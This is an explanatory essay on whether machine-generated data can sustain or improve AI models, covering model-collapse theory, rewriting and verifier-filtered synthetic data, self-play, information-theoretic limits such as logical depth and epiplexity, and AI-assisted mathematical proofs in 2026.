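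A model that escapes the trap can still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the model's long-run behaviour. For a fair coin with one real flip and many generated ones per generation, it implies that the model's estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate keeps changing, but at any given time it is no better than a random guess. With 50 real flips per generation, it would be within 5 percentage points of the truth about two thirds of the time.

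The single-observation result therefore doesn't show that one human document could protect a language model. Every generation needs an outside observation, and even that only rules out permanent collapse. A coin has just one parameter, so any flip helps estimate it, but a document about church towers provides almost no information about hoopoes. If a model has a separate parameter for every possible outcome, one outside observation can restore only the outcome it contains. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their classical theory assumes.

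### How much real data is enough?

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that when data accumulates across generations, the real share can shrink towards zero without causing collapse. After T generations with n examples each, only 1/T of the data is real. Yet with high probability the parameter error stays below a constant multiple of 1/√n, as long as n exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of T. This threshold grows slowly with T, so a modest increase in n allows for many more generations.

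The proof requires smoothness, which roughly means that small changes in a model's parameters never change its distribution drastically. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness conditions, at least approximately. The proof also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true data distribution exactly. This is harder to accept for language, since there is no reason to think that any setting does so for human writing.

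To show that some such conditions are necessary, they constructed a family of distributions that collapses in the second generation even though the original data is kept. The real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is excellent, but it puts a tiny probability on values between 2 and 3, so there is a fair chance that one of its n samples lands there. The family also includes extremely narrow spikes. A spike on the stray sample makes that sample so probable that maximum likelihood gives the spike substantial weight, which leaves the second model far from the true distribution. The example is artificial, but it shows that a single generated error can outweigh any amount of real data if the model is sensitive enough.

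*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds, more pessimistically, that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Barzilai and Shamir explain that its set-up differs from theirs. It has only one round of training, and the synthetic answers come from a bad model that differs from reality by a given amount, so more data from that model only reinforces its mistakes. In Barzilai and Shamir's loop, the first generating model learned from real data, and with a large sample it is already close to the truth. The quality of the generated data therefore matters as well as its share.

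People also keep adding new data to the web, often with no label to distinguish it from generated text. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study this case with Gaussians. In each round, a new batch of unlabelled real and generated samples joins the pool, and the model trains on the whole pool. The new real samples make up some fraction of that pool, and the model converges to the true distribution if and only if these fractions add up to infinity over all rounds.

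With batches of equal size, the batch in round t is about 1/t of the pool, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Any constant real share is therefore enough, even 1%. The share can also decline, if it does so slowly. A share that falls like 1/ln t works, but one that falls like 1/√t does not.

However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times as much. Knowing which samples are real would make it possible to discard the synthetic ones. In a pool of a million samples where each new batch is 90% to 95% synthetic, this would improve accuracy as much as having about 1,000 times more real data. This is a good reason to preserve text that we are certain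 humans wrote.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on small photographs. With any fixed share of fresh real images, every later generation had a better FID than the first. Without fresh real images, FID never improved, but it stayed bounded. When most of the new images were model-generated, improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict.

If developers don't keep old data, fresh data has to do more of the work. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, study diffusion models that train in each round on a share α of fresh data, with the rest coming from the current model. When the errors in each round are small, the contribution of an error made m generations ago shrinks by a factor of

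(1 − α)^(2m).

With 10% fresh data, an error from five generations ago still has about 35% of its original effect, compared with about 0.1% at 50% fresh data. If every generation adds the same small error, the accumulated error is about 5.3 times a single generation's error at 10% fresh data and 1.3 times at 50%. Fresh data makes old errors fade, but the model keeps making new ones, so its distance from the truth reaches zero only if the new errors shrink too.

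### What the archive can't supply

Without fresh data, the best these methods can do is keep a model close to the archive. In the formula for linear regression, the first term is the error due to the limited original sample, and no later generation reduces it. Turgeman and Tirer likewise prove that, for Gaussians, if no real data arrives after the first round, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value, however large the pool becomes. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes limiting the decline from preventing it. According to its review of earlier work, prevention had always involved information from outside the loop, such as fresh real data or a verifier that selects among the outputs.

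In an apparent exception, Kazdan and colleagues found that training on accumulated synthetic data sometimes gave a lower error on real test data than training on the original data alone. In one of these cases, the model assumed that values close to a known data point are also likely, and the generated points filled gaps between the real ones. This assumption helped the model make better use of the original sample, but it would not have revealed a separate cluster that the sample had missed completely.

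The same is true of the birdwatching archive. Suppose nightjars live in the area, but nobody has recorded one because they are active at night. Keeping the archive in every training set keeps hoopoes in the model's output indefinitely, but it gives the model no evidence about how common nightjars are. To get that evidence, someone would have to go out after dark or leave a microphone running.

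## How can machine-made data improve a model?

Keeping the archive in the training data protects a model from collapse but doesn't improve it. Yet developers deliberately generate trillions of tokens of synthetic data, and models trained on a mix of human and synthetic text often beat models trained on human text alone. Developers get this benefit in three main ways: they rewrite existing text, generate many candidates and keep the good ones, and have models set and solve their own tasks.

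### Why plain self-training fails

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training without rewriting, self-set tasks or an outside verifier. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from a few tokens of real text, and continued its pretraining on them. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the starting text. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Selecting texts by the model's own perplexity didn't raise the score above its starting point. Training instead on a billion tokens from the curated corpus that OLMo-2's developers use for later training raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's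 unchanged, so the training settings alone don't explain the decline.

There is a simple reason to expect no improvement. A model that gives heads a probability of 60% generates about 60% heads, and the best fit to that data is the model it started from. The same holds for a language model. Let P(x) be the probability it gives to text x, and let ∇ stand for the change in a quantity as the weights change. Averaged over the model's own samples, the initial push on the weights is

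Σ P(x) ∇log P(x) = Σ ∇P(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only sampling error is left to move the weights. Generated data can help only if it differs from the model's ordinary output in a useful direction.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement comes from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". They inferred this from the contrast with other studies and didn't test such a pipeline themselves. Whether they are right depends on what people contribute to the methods that work.

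### Rewriting

Machine-made data can restate a fact in forms that are easier for a model to use. Suppose a note in the birdwatching archive reads "Hoopoe by the mill, first since 1987." A model trained on the note may learn to complete that sentence and still fail when someone asks in which year a hoopoe had last appeared. Another model can rewrite the note as a question and answer, a row in a table or a paragraph about local birds, without changing the fact.

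*Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compares training on rewritten text with training repeatedly on the same text. The developers trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through the data | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
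| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The gain from the first rewriting was more than twice the gain from the additional variety. This could mean that the form of a text matters more than the number of versions, but the rewriting model may also have added facts of its own. The developers automatically compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. They made at most two rewritten versions of other large collections of factual text.

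Some kinds of rewriting work much better than others. To compare them, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained many copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, usually on equal parts web text and rewritten text, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset scored 13.8. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, so changing only the style did not help. Pages turned into tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or mathematical problems scored between 14.3 and 15.3.

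A larger rewriter did not necessarily produce better training data. Data from a model with 1 billion parameters scored 15.3, while data from one with 27 billion scored 14.8. Following instructions perfectly did not guarantee better data either. Qwen 3 included both a problem and a solution in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions in only 68% of its outputs. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs had identical openings, and SmolLM2's more varied data trained better models.

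Rewriting can also make low-quality text useful for training. When the researchers replaced half of a high-quality web dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar result in German, where models trained only on rewritten lower-quality text matched models trained on better originals. However, in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on rewritten text did worse on tests of everyday common sense. Adding ordinary web pages restored much of this ability.

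None of this shows whether a developer can benefit from rewriting without a stronger model to learn from. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, came close to testing this directly. They collected 5 billion tokens of web text, all archived before 2023 to limit machine-written material, and trained a rewriting model on it. They then showed this model 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, and had it rewrite the whole collection. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture led to better predictions of real text than any amount of training on the originals alone. The stronger model's examples made up about 0.14% of the collection, too little to have added much knowledge.

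Producing the rewrites takes computing power. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and rewriting a token with a model of N_r parameters takes about 4N_r, half for reading the source and half for writing the new version. If the two models are the same size, producing and training on a rewritten token therefore takes about two thirds more computation than training on an original one. Rewriting is more worthwhile when a developer would otherwise have to repeat the same text many times. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% when the computing budget was enough for three passes through the originals to 71% when it was enough for 24.

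A model can also outperform the model that rewrote some of its training data. In a larger run by Roberts and colleagues, SmolLM2 wrote 32% of the training data. The new model was trained with about a tenth of the compute used to train SmolLM2, but it predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did.

*It's All Training* (2026) tests the extreme case of training on synthetic text alone. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. At equal compute, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored at least 16 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents. But the SYNTH model lagged behind similar open models on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. SYNTH also did badly in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues,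 scoring 10.0 against 13.8 for the best web dataset. That comparison used a different test format and shorter training, so the value of a synthetic dataset depends on how researchers measure it.

### What laboratories report

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of synthetic pretraining data. It describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data in all, including worked reasoning, which people seldom write down, for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks.

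At this scale, the main difficulty was repetition. The developers gave each prompt several independent attributes and sampled them in different combinations, which yielded about 66 billion possible prompts for programming tasks alone. They also based some of the text on documents from an index of 994 million web pages. Repetitive text compresses into less space, so they measured variety by compressing the results. The final data compressed about as much as natural text and code.

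Other developers build on one another's models and data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes new synthetic data from stronger open models as well as the company's own. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from NVIDIA-released datasets that contain both natural and synthetic text. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much of their training data is synthetic, so there is no comparable figure for the strongest models.

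The K2-Horizon developers did not check most of their synthetic pretraining data for correctness. They reasoned that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filtering would discard them and reduce variety. They removed only defects that spoil a whole text, such as endless repetition. They used verifiers later, during reinforcement learning.

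### Generating and filtering

Suppose a model generates 16 candidate solutions to a problem and a verifier keeps one. Choosing one of 16 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, as much as four yes-or-no answers. The verifier's choice can therefore add at most 4 bits to each kept sample, and the rest of the sample's information comes from the generator.

The same limit applies to probabilities. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive a formula for what happens when someone keeps one of K candidates and the next model learns the resulting distribution perfectly. It implies that

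P_new(x) ≤ K × P_old(x).

With K = 16, a proof that the model finds once in a million attempts would take about five rounds to become common, since 16⁵ is roughly a million. This assumes that the proof appears among the candidates, because the verifier can only keep proofs that the model generates.

A stricter verifier adds more information, but each additional bit doubles the number of candidates the model has to generate. A human-written text can add far more. If a model's average penalty on a new text is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) per token, then 1,000 tokens contain about 1,440 bits that the model couldn't predict. Most of those bits concern incidental wording, though, while the verifier's four bits may distinguish a valid proof from 15 failed ones.

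Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show how much a generator can gain from such selection. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases. The candidate with the highest probability under the network was that accurate in only 19%, so the network often produced a good answer that its own probabilities didn't identify.

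The researchers then trained new networks on the generated answers. Without verification, even 10 million examples produced a worse network than the original. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. A flawed verifier still produced a better network than the original, as long as it rejected at least about half of the wrong answers.

Their theory explains why verifiers need not be perfect. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, and suppose the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. For a simple two-way classification problem with unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

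p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and completely wrong if p is above this threshold. The condition just means that most of the answers the verifier keeps are correct. If it keeps every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, the generator can be wrong almost 80% of the time. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%.

This gives some support to the K2-Horizon developers' decision not to check every solution. Occasional errors do little harm if correct examples outnumber them. But if a generator always makes the same mistake on one kind of problem, wrong answers will outnumber correct ones for that kind of problem, even if the generator is accurate on others.

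A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model write summaries of news articles. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the summaries it selected worked about as well as training on randomly chosen ones. Training on Llama 2's own selection worked better, and the resulting model surpassed the original generator. This improvement still relied on outside data. The original generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the new model learned from many human-written articles that the generator had not trained on.

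### When preference does the filtering

People often act as the filter. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks a favourite. Datasets collected from such services contain mostly the winners. Ferbach and colleagues analyse what happens when each new model trains only on them, using the same kind of preference score r(x) as a reward model. When the number of candidates is very large, t rounds of selection turn the original distribution P₀ into

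P_t(x) ∝ P₀(x) × e^(t·r(x)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The same formula describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a weight on high scores that grows every round. The average score therefore rises and the variance of the scores falls to zero, until only the outputs with the highest score remain.

Even mild preferences can have this effect. Suppose half of a model's pictures show sunsets and half show streets, and users choose the sunset two times out of three when they see one of each. If the next training set consists of pictures users chose from random pairs, 58% of it will be sunsets. After ten rounds of choosing and retraining with the same preference, sunsets will make up 98%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same tendency in an experiment with small photographs in ten categories. The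 model produced more and more aeroplanes, the category with the highest preference score.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best possible distribution, and that the average score still ends up higher than at the start. Selecting for correctness can also narrow output, because a verifier that accepts any valid proof gives no extra reward for finding a different one.

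### Self-play and self-set tasks

A verifier needs tasks and candidate answers, and games supply both. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, goes back at least to the backgammon program TD-Gammon (*SPADE*, 2026). Go offers an unusually clear comparison between training with and without human data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate about 30 million positions from human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played random moves at first. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

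AlphaGo Zero used a search that looked ahead from each position and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's move and the winner of the game, which the rules determined exactly with almost no computation. This training made the next search stronger, which in turn produced better training data. Human games had helped train AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without them. AlphaZero later applied the method to chess and shogi.

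*Absolute Zero* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning about computer programs. A single language model proposes tasks and tries to solve them. In some tasks it predicts a program's output, in others it finds an input that would produce a given output, and in others it writes a program to match several examples. A code executor runs each proposed program to make sure it is valid and gives the same result every time, and later checks the answers. If the model solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

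1 − s, or 0 if every attempt fails.

The best tasks are therefore hard but possible, and they change as the solver improves. The process started from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting models outperformed others trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. However, "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the starting model had already learned from human text and code.

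Later work has removed more of the human material or moved to harder domains. *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning about long documents, where the model has to invent both the document and the question and keep them consistent. The paper also describes R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver improve together, and methods that replace the verifier with a majority vote among the model's own answers. A vote is a weaker check than running a program because a majority of the answers can share the same mistake.

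*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes two models that start with random weights and never train on natural data. The generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and the learner predicts the bytes these programs produce. The generator earns rewards for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. The learner's predictions of natural data nevertheless improve predictably as computing power grows. This is an early proof of concept. Computation can evidently teach a model general patterns that also occur in human text, but this learner has had no opportunity to learn facts about the world, such as the capital of France.

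### Who or what does the verifying

Most successful methods rely on one of a small number of verifiers.

| Task | Verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | AlphaGo Zero |
| Short programs | Running the code | *Absolute Zero* |
| Olympiad geometry | A program that checks deductions | AlphaGeometry |
| Multi-step computer tasks | A program that scores the outcome | *K2-Horizon* |
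| News summaries | Comparison with human summaries | Feng and colleagues |
| Images | Users who pick a favourite | Ferbach and colleagues |
| Open-ended answers | A model that applies a rubric | *Kimi K2* |

The first three checks in the table take few resources to run and are almost never wrong about the property they test. But they don't test everything that matters, since a program can pass every test and be impossible to maintain. The checks further down depend on human examples, human choices or another model's judgement.

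*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play research has focused on code and mathematics because they have reliable automatic verifiers. It takes on the harder task of detecting invented claims by training a detector on responses that other models generate for the purpose. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual challenger and solver, so that the system learns to evaluate answers as well as produce them. Such judges extend self-play to more tasks, but they can consistently miss certain errors. There is also no easy way to verify whether a novel is moving or a research question is worth years of work, and in medicine a reliable verdict may require a long clinical trial.

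### A fixed design or a continuing supply?

People designed the pipelines that work, as Nakamura and colleagues rightly say, but the design is often small and computers can reuse it indefinitely. Niklaus and colleagues used four prompts to produce 1.35 billion rewritten documents. Roberts and colleagues reused those prompts and added 1,000 examples written by a model. People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a learning algorithm, and it played millions of games without further advice. The rewriting methods, however, also needed source text from the archive.

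Developers keep revising their designs. SYNTH's developers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after intermediate tests revealed gaps. K2-Horizon's developers changed their data mixture after they forecast that the best mixture for a small model would be the worst of three for a large one. These decisions required very little human data, but someone had to notice a problem and decide what would count as an improvement.

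Self-play already automates part of this work. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* learns which tasks to set, a decision that people make in most other pipelines. Another model could presumably revise the prompts and compare the results on a benchmark. None of these studies tests whether a system could choose the benchmark without people.

The clearest case of people continuing to supply new information is when they choose among a model's outputs. Each choice among four pictures provides at most two bits, and a reward model can reproduce many such choices without asking anyone again. But people's tastes change, and a reward model trained on this year's choices won't reflect later changes.

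## Can computation create new knowledge without new data?

AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person, starting from only the rules and a learning algorithm. It seems obvious that it learned a great deal, yet two basic results in information theory appear to imply that it learned almost nothing, because a computation can't output more information than went into it. Both results are correct, and they are the best argument that AI needs a continuing supply of outside data.

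### The argument that it cannot

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average of log₂ 1/P(x) over its possible values, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W. According to the data-processing inequality, if someone computes Y from X alone, with or without the help of random numbers, then

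I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Suppose X is the birdwatching archive and W is whether nightjars breed nearby. If the archive reduces the uncertainty about W from 1 bit to 0.9 bits, then a model with only the archive can't reduce it below 0.9 bits on average, however well it reasons.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object instead of a probability distribution. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, since a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. For any program f,

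K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The proof is simple. Take the shortest program for x and run f on its output. The two together are a program for f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be much longer.

AlphaGo Zero's weights take up many megabytes, but a short program containing the rules of Go, the learning algorithm and a random seed can produce them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same reasoning applies to synthetic data. Models usually sample with pseudorandom generators, which expand a short seed into numbers that look random. The synthetic data therefore adds almost nothing to the complexity of the model and the original data.

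A theorem's truth follows from the axioms, so an ideal reasoner gives it a probability of 1 and gains log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information from its proof.

### The cost of computing

Neither inequality accounts for how long a computation takes. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the rules determine the best move in each. A short program could find that move by working through every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. AlphaGo Zero's weights are valuable because they store the results of a more manageable computation, so nobody has to repeat it.

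Philosophers had met the same puzzle in logic. If the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, it is unclear how anyone could learn something from a proof. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction and proposed an answer in the 1960s and 1970s. He measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. Some descriptions of a possible world contain hidden contradictions, which appear only when someone considers more individuals and the relations between them. Hintikka's *depth information* excludes these descriptions from the start, so deduction can't increase it. His *surface information* includes them as possibilities until their contradictions appear, so deduction can increase it by exposing the contradictions. For example, when a geometer adds a line to a figure, the line introduces new points, and their relations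 to the old ones rule out cases that had looked possible.

Hintikka's measure doesn't capture all the difficulty of reasoning, though. It counts no new information in conclusions reached using only "and", "or" and "not". By this measure, the solution to a sudoku adds nothing to the clues, although a very large sudoku could take impractically long to solve.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of an object as, roughly, the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest program, or from one almost as short. A string of a million zeros is shallow, and so is a random string, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A complete table of the best moves in Go would be extremely deep. Bennett also proved that a fast program can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a very small probability if it uses random numbers, a result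 he called the slow growth law. The only ways to get a deep object are to compute for a long time or to copy from something that is already deep.

By this account, the archive of human writing is useful to AI because it records both observations, which no amount of computing could replace, and the results of centuries of thinking, which a computer could in principle work out again.

### Epiplexity

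Logical depth measures how much computation it took to produce an object, but not how much a learner with limited time can extract from it. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity to measure the latter. They start from three claims that hold for Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity but seem to conflict with experience.

- Deterministic processes can't increase information. Yet self-play produces strong strategies from simple rules.
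- The total information in two things doesn't depend on the order in which someone learns them. Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.
- A model that makes its training data as probable as possible can at best match the process that generated the data. Yet to predict the murderer's name near the end of a mystery, a reader has to work it out from the evidence, while the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards.

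To define epiplexity, take an observer who can only use programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P assigns probabilities to possible data. Among these programs, find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits it takes to specify the data with the help of the program's predictions. If P* is the best program, then

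S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can find. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

As an invented example, take a dataset of a million bits and suppose that only three programs are fast enough.

| Program | Length | Bits left to specify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
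| Captures the main patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Captures many minor patterns too | 400,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |

The middle program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. The longest program predicts better, but its extra length adds more bits than its better predictions save.

Deterministic programs can create information for an observer with limited computing time. Suppose a cryptographically secure generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But an observer who doesn't have time to try all the seeds can't distinguish the output from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero because this observer can find no pattern in it. Finzi and colleagues prove general versions of both the time-bounded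 entropy and epiplexity claims, assuming secure generators exist.

Their theorems guarantee much less about structure. They prove that some data has an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its size. This minimum grows slowly, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30. The evidence that computation can create a lot of learnable structure comes from their experiments.

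### Structure from eight-bit rules

Searching through all programs is impossible, so the researchers trained neural networks and estimated how much information each one had absorbed. The simplest estimate is the area under the training curve, which adds up, for every training example, the penalty at the time minus the penalty the finished model would get. The area is small for random data, because the penalty never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. It is larger for rich data, because the penalty keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

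One experiment used data from elementary cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules.

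| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple and repetitive | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Near the maximum | Near zero |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

All three datasets took about the same amount of computation to make, so computing power alone doesn't produce structure. The choice of program also matters.

A second experiment tested whether a model can learn more than the generating program contains. The researchers applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and had a model predict the result from the rest. The generating program only applies the rule and deletes the hidden cells, but the model has to reason backwards. If ten cells are missing, there are 1,024 possible starting rows, and each cell of the result that the model sees eliminates some of them. The models reached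 the lowest possible penalty, but the computing power this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity also rose as more cells were hidden.

In an easier version, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. When the researchers hid part of the table, the model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when the model needed both skills, although the generating program never estimated anything.

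More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a model learns. In another test with rule 54, models without enough computing power to apply the rule step by step learned about the moving patterns it produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a description of the patterns. Much of a learner's knowledge may be a way to work within limited computing time.

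### Does computed structure transfer?

A model could learn a great deal about cellular automata and still be useless for anything else. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to a given task, but they find some evidence that the learned structure transfers to other tasks. They trained models on chess games in two formats, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. Given enough computing power, the position-first format produced higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on that format were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and considerably better at judging which side was ahead. Reordering the data therefore changed what the models learned, even though both formats contained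 the same games.

Other researchers have pretrained language models on procedural data, which simple programs generate. In 2024 Shiyang Zhang and others trained models on cellular automata and then tested them on different tasks. The rules that helped most belonged to the same complex class as rule 54.

Together with *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, these results suggest that some of what models get from human text is a general skill at finding patterns, which a program could also teach. But human text still has an advantage in epiplexity. In a comparison at equal computing power, web text had the most, followed by chess games, and a collection of small model-generated images had the least. More than 99% of the information in those images was random.

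### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because people had already spent decades or centuries on the open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and people working with them had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. How often a problem is mentioned is only a rough guide to its difficulty, but a change this large doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

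Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This does not support the suspicion that the systems mostly found counterexamples, some of which a computer can find by trying many cases.

Many of the results came out on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. By a very rough estimate, each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

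On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified all the steps the next day with several proof checkers.

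None of these proofs used a new experiment or survey. They added no information in Shannon's sense, but mathematicians know far more than they did a year ago.

### What the systems took from people

However, the systems started with more than the axioms. People had posed the problems, built Lean, and written the mathematics on which the models trained. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the way OpenAI's model had solved two problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. The model drew on both papers, but nobody had applied the trick before to these two problems, which in Sauer's view could hardly be further apart.

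In August, Claude produced an earlier result on how many of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. Claude downloaded 54 papers and produced 31 million tokens over two sessions. All 650 ideas from the first session failed. Anthropic presents the result as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also builds on earlier human work. The Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov had found an argument for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His argument relies on repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated roots with theta lifts, an established tool. Among other contributions, Claude suggested chaining together a huge number of lifts, about √X for a sum of length X.

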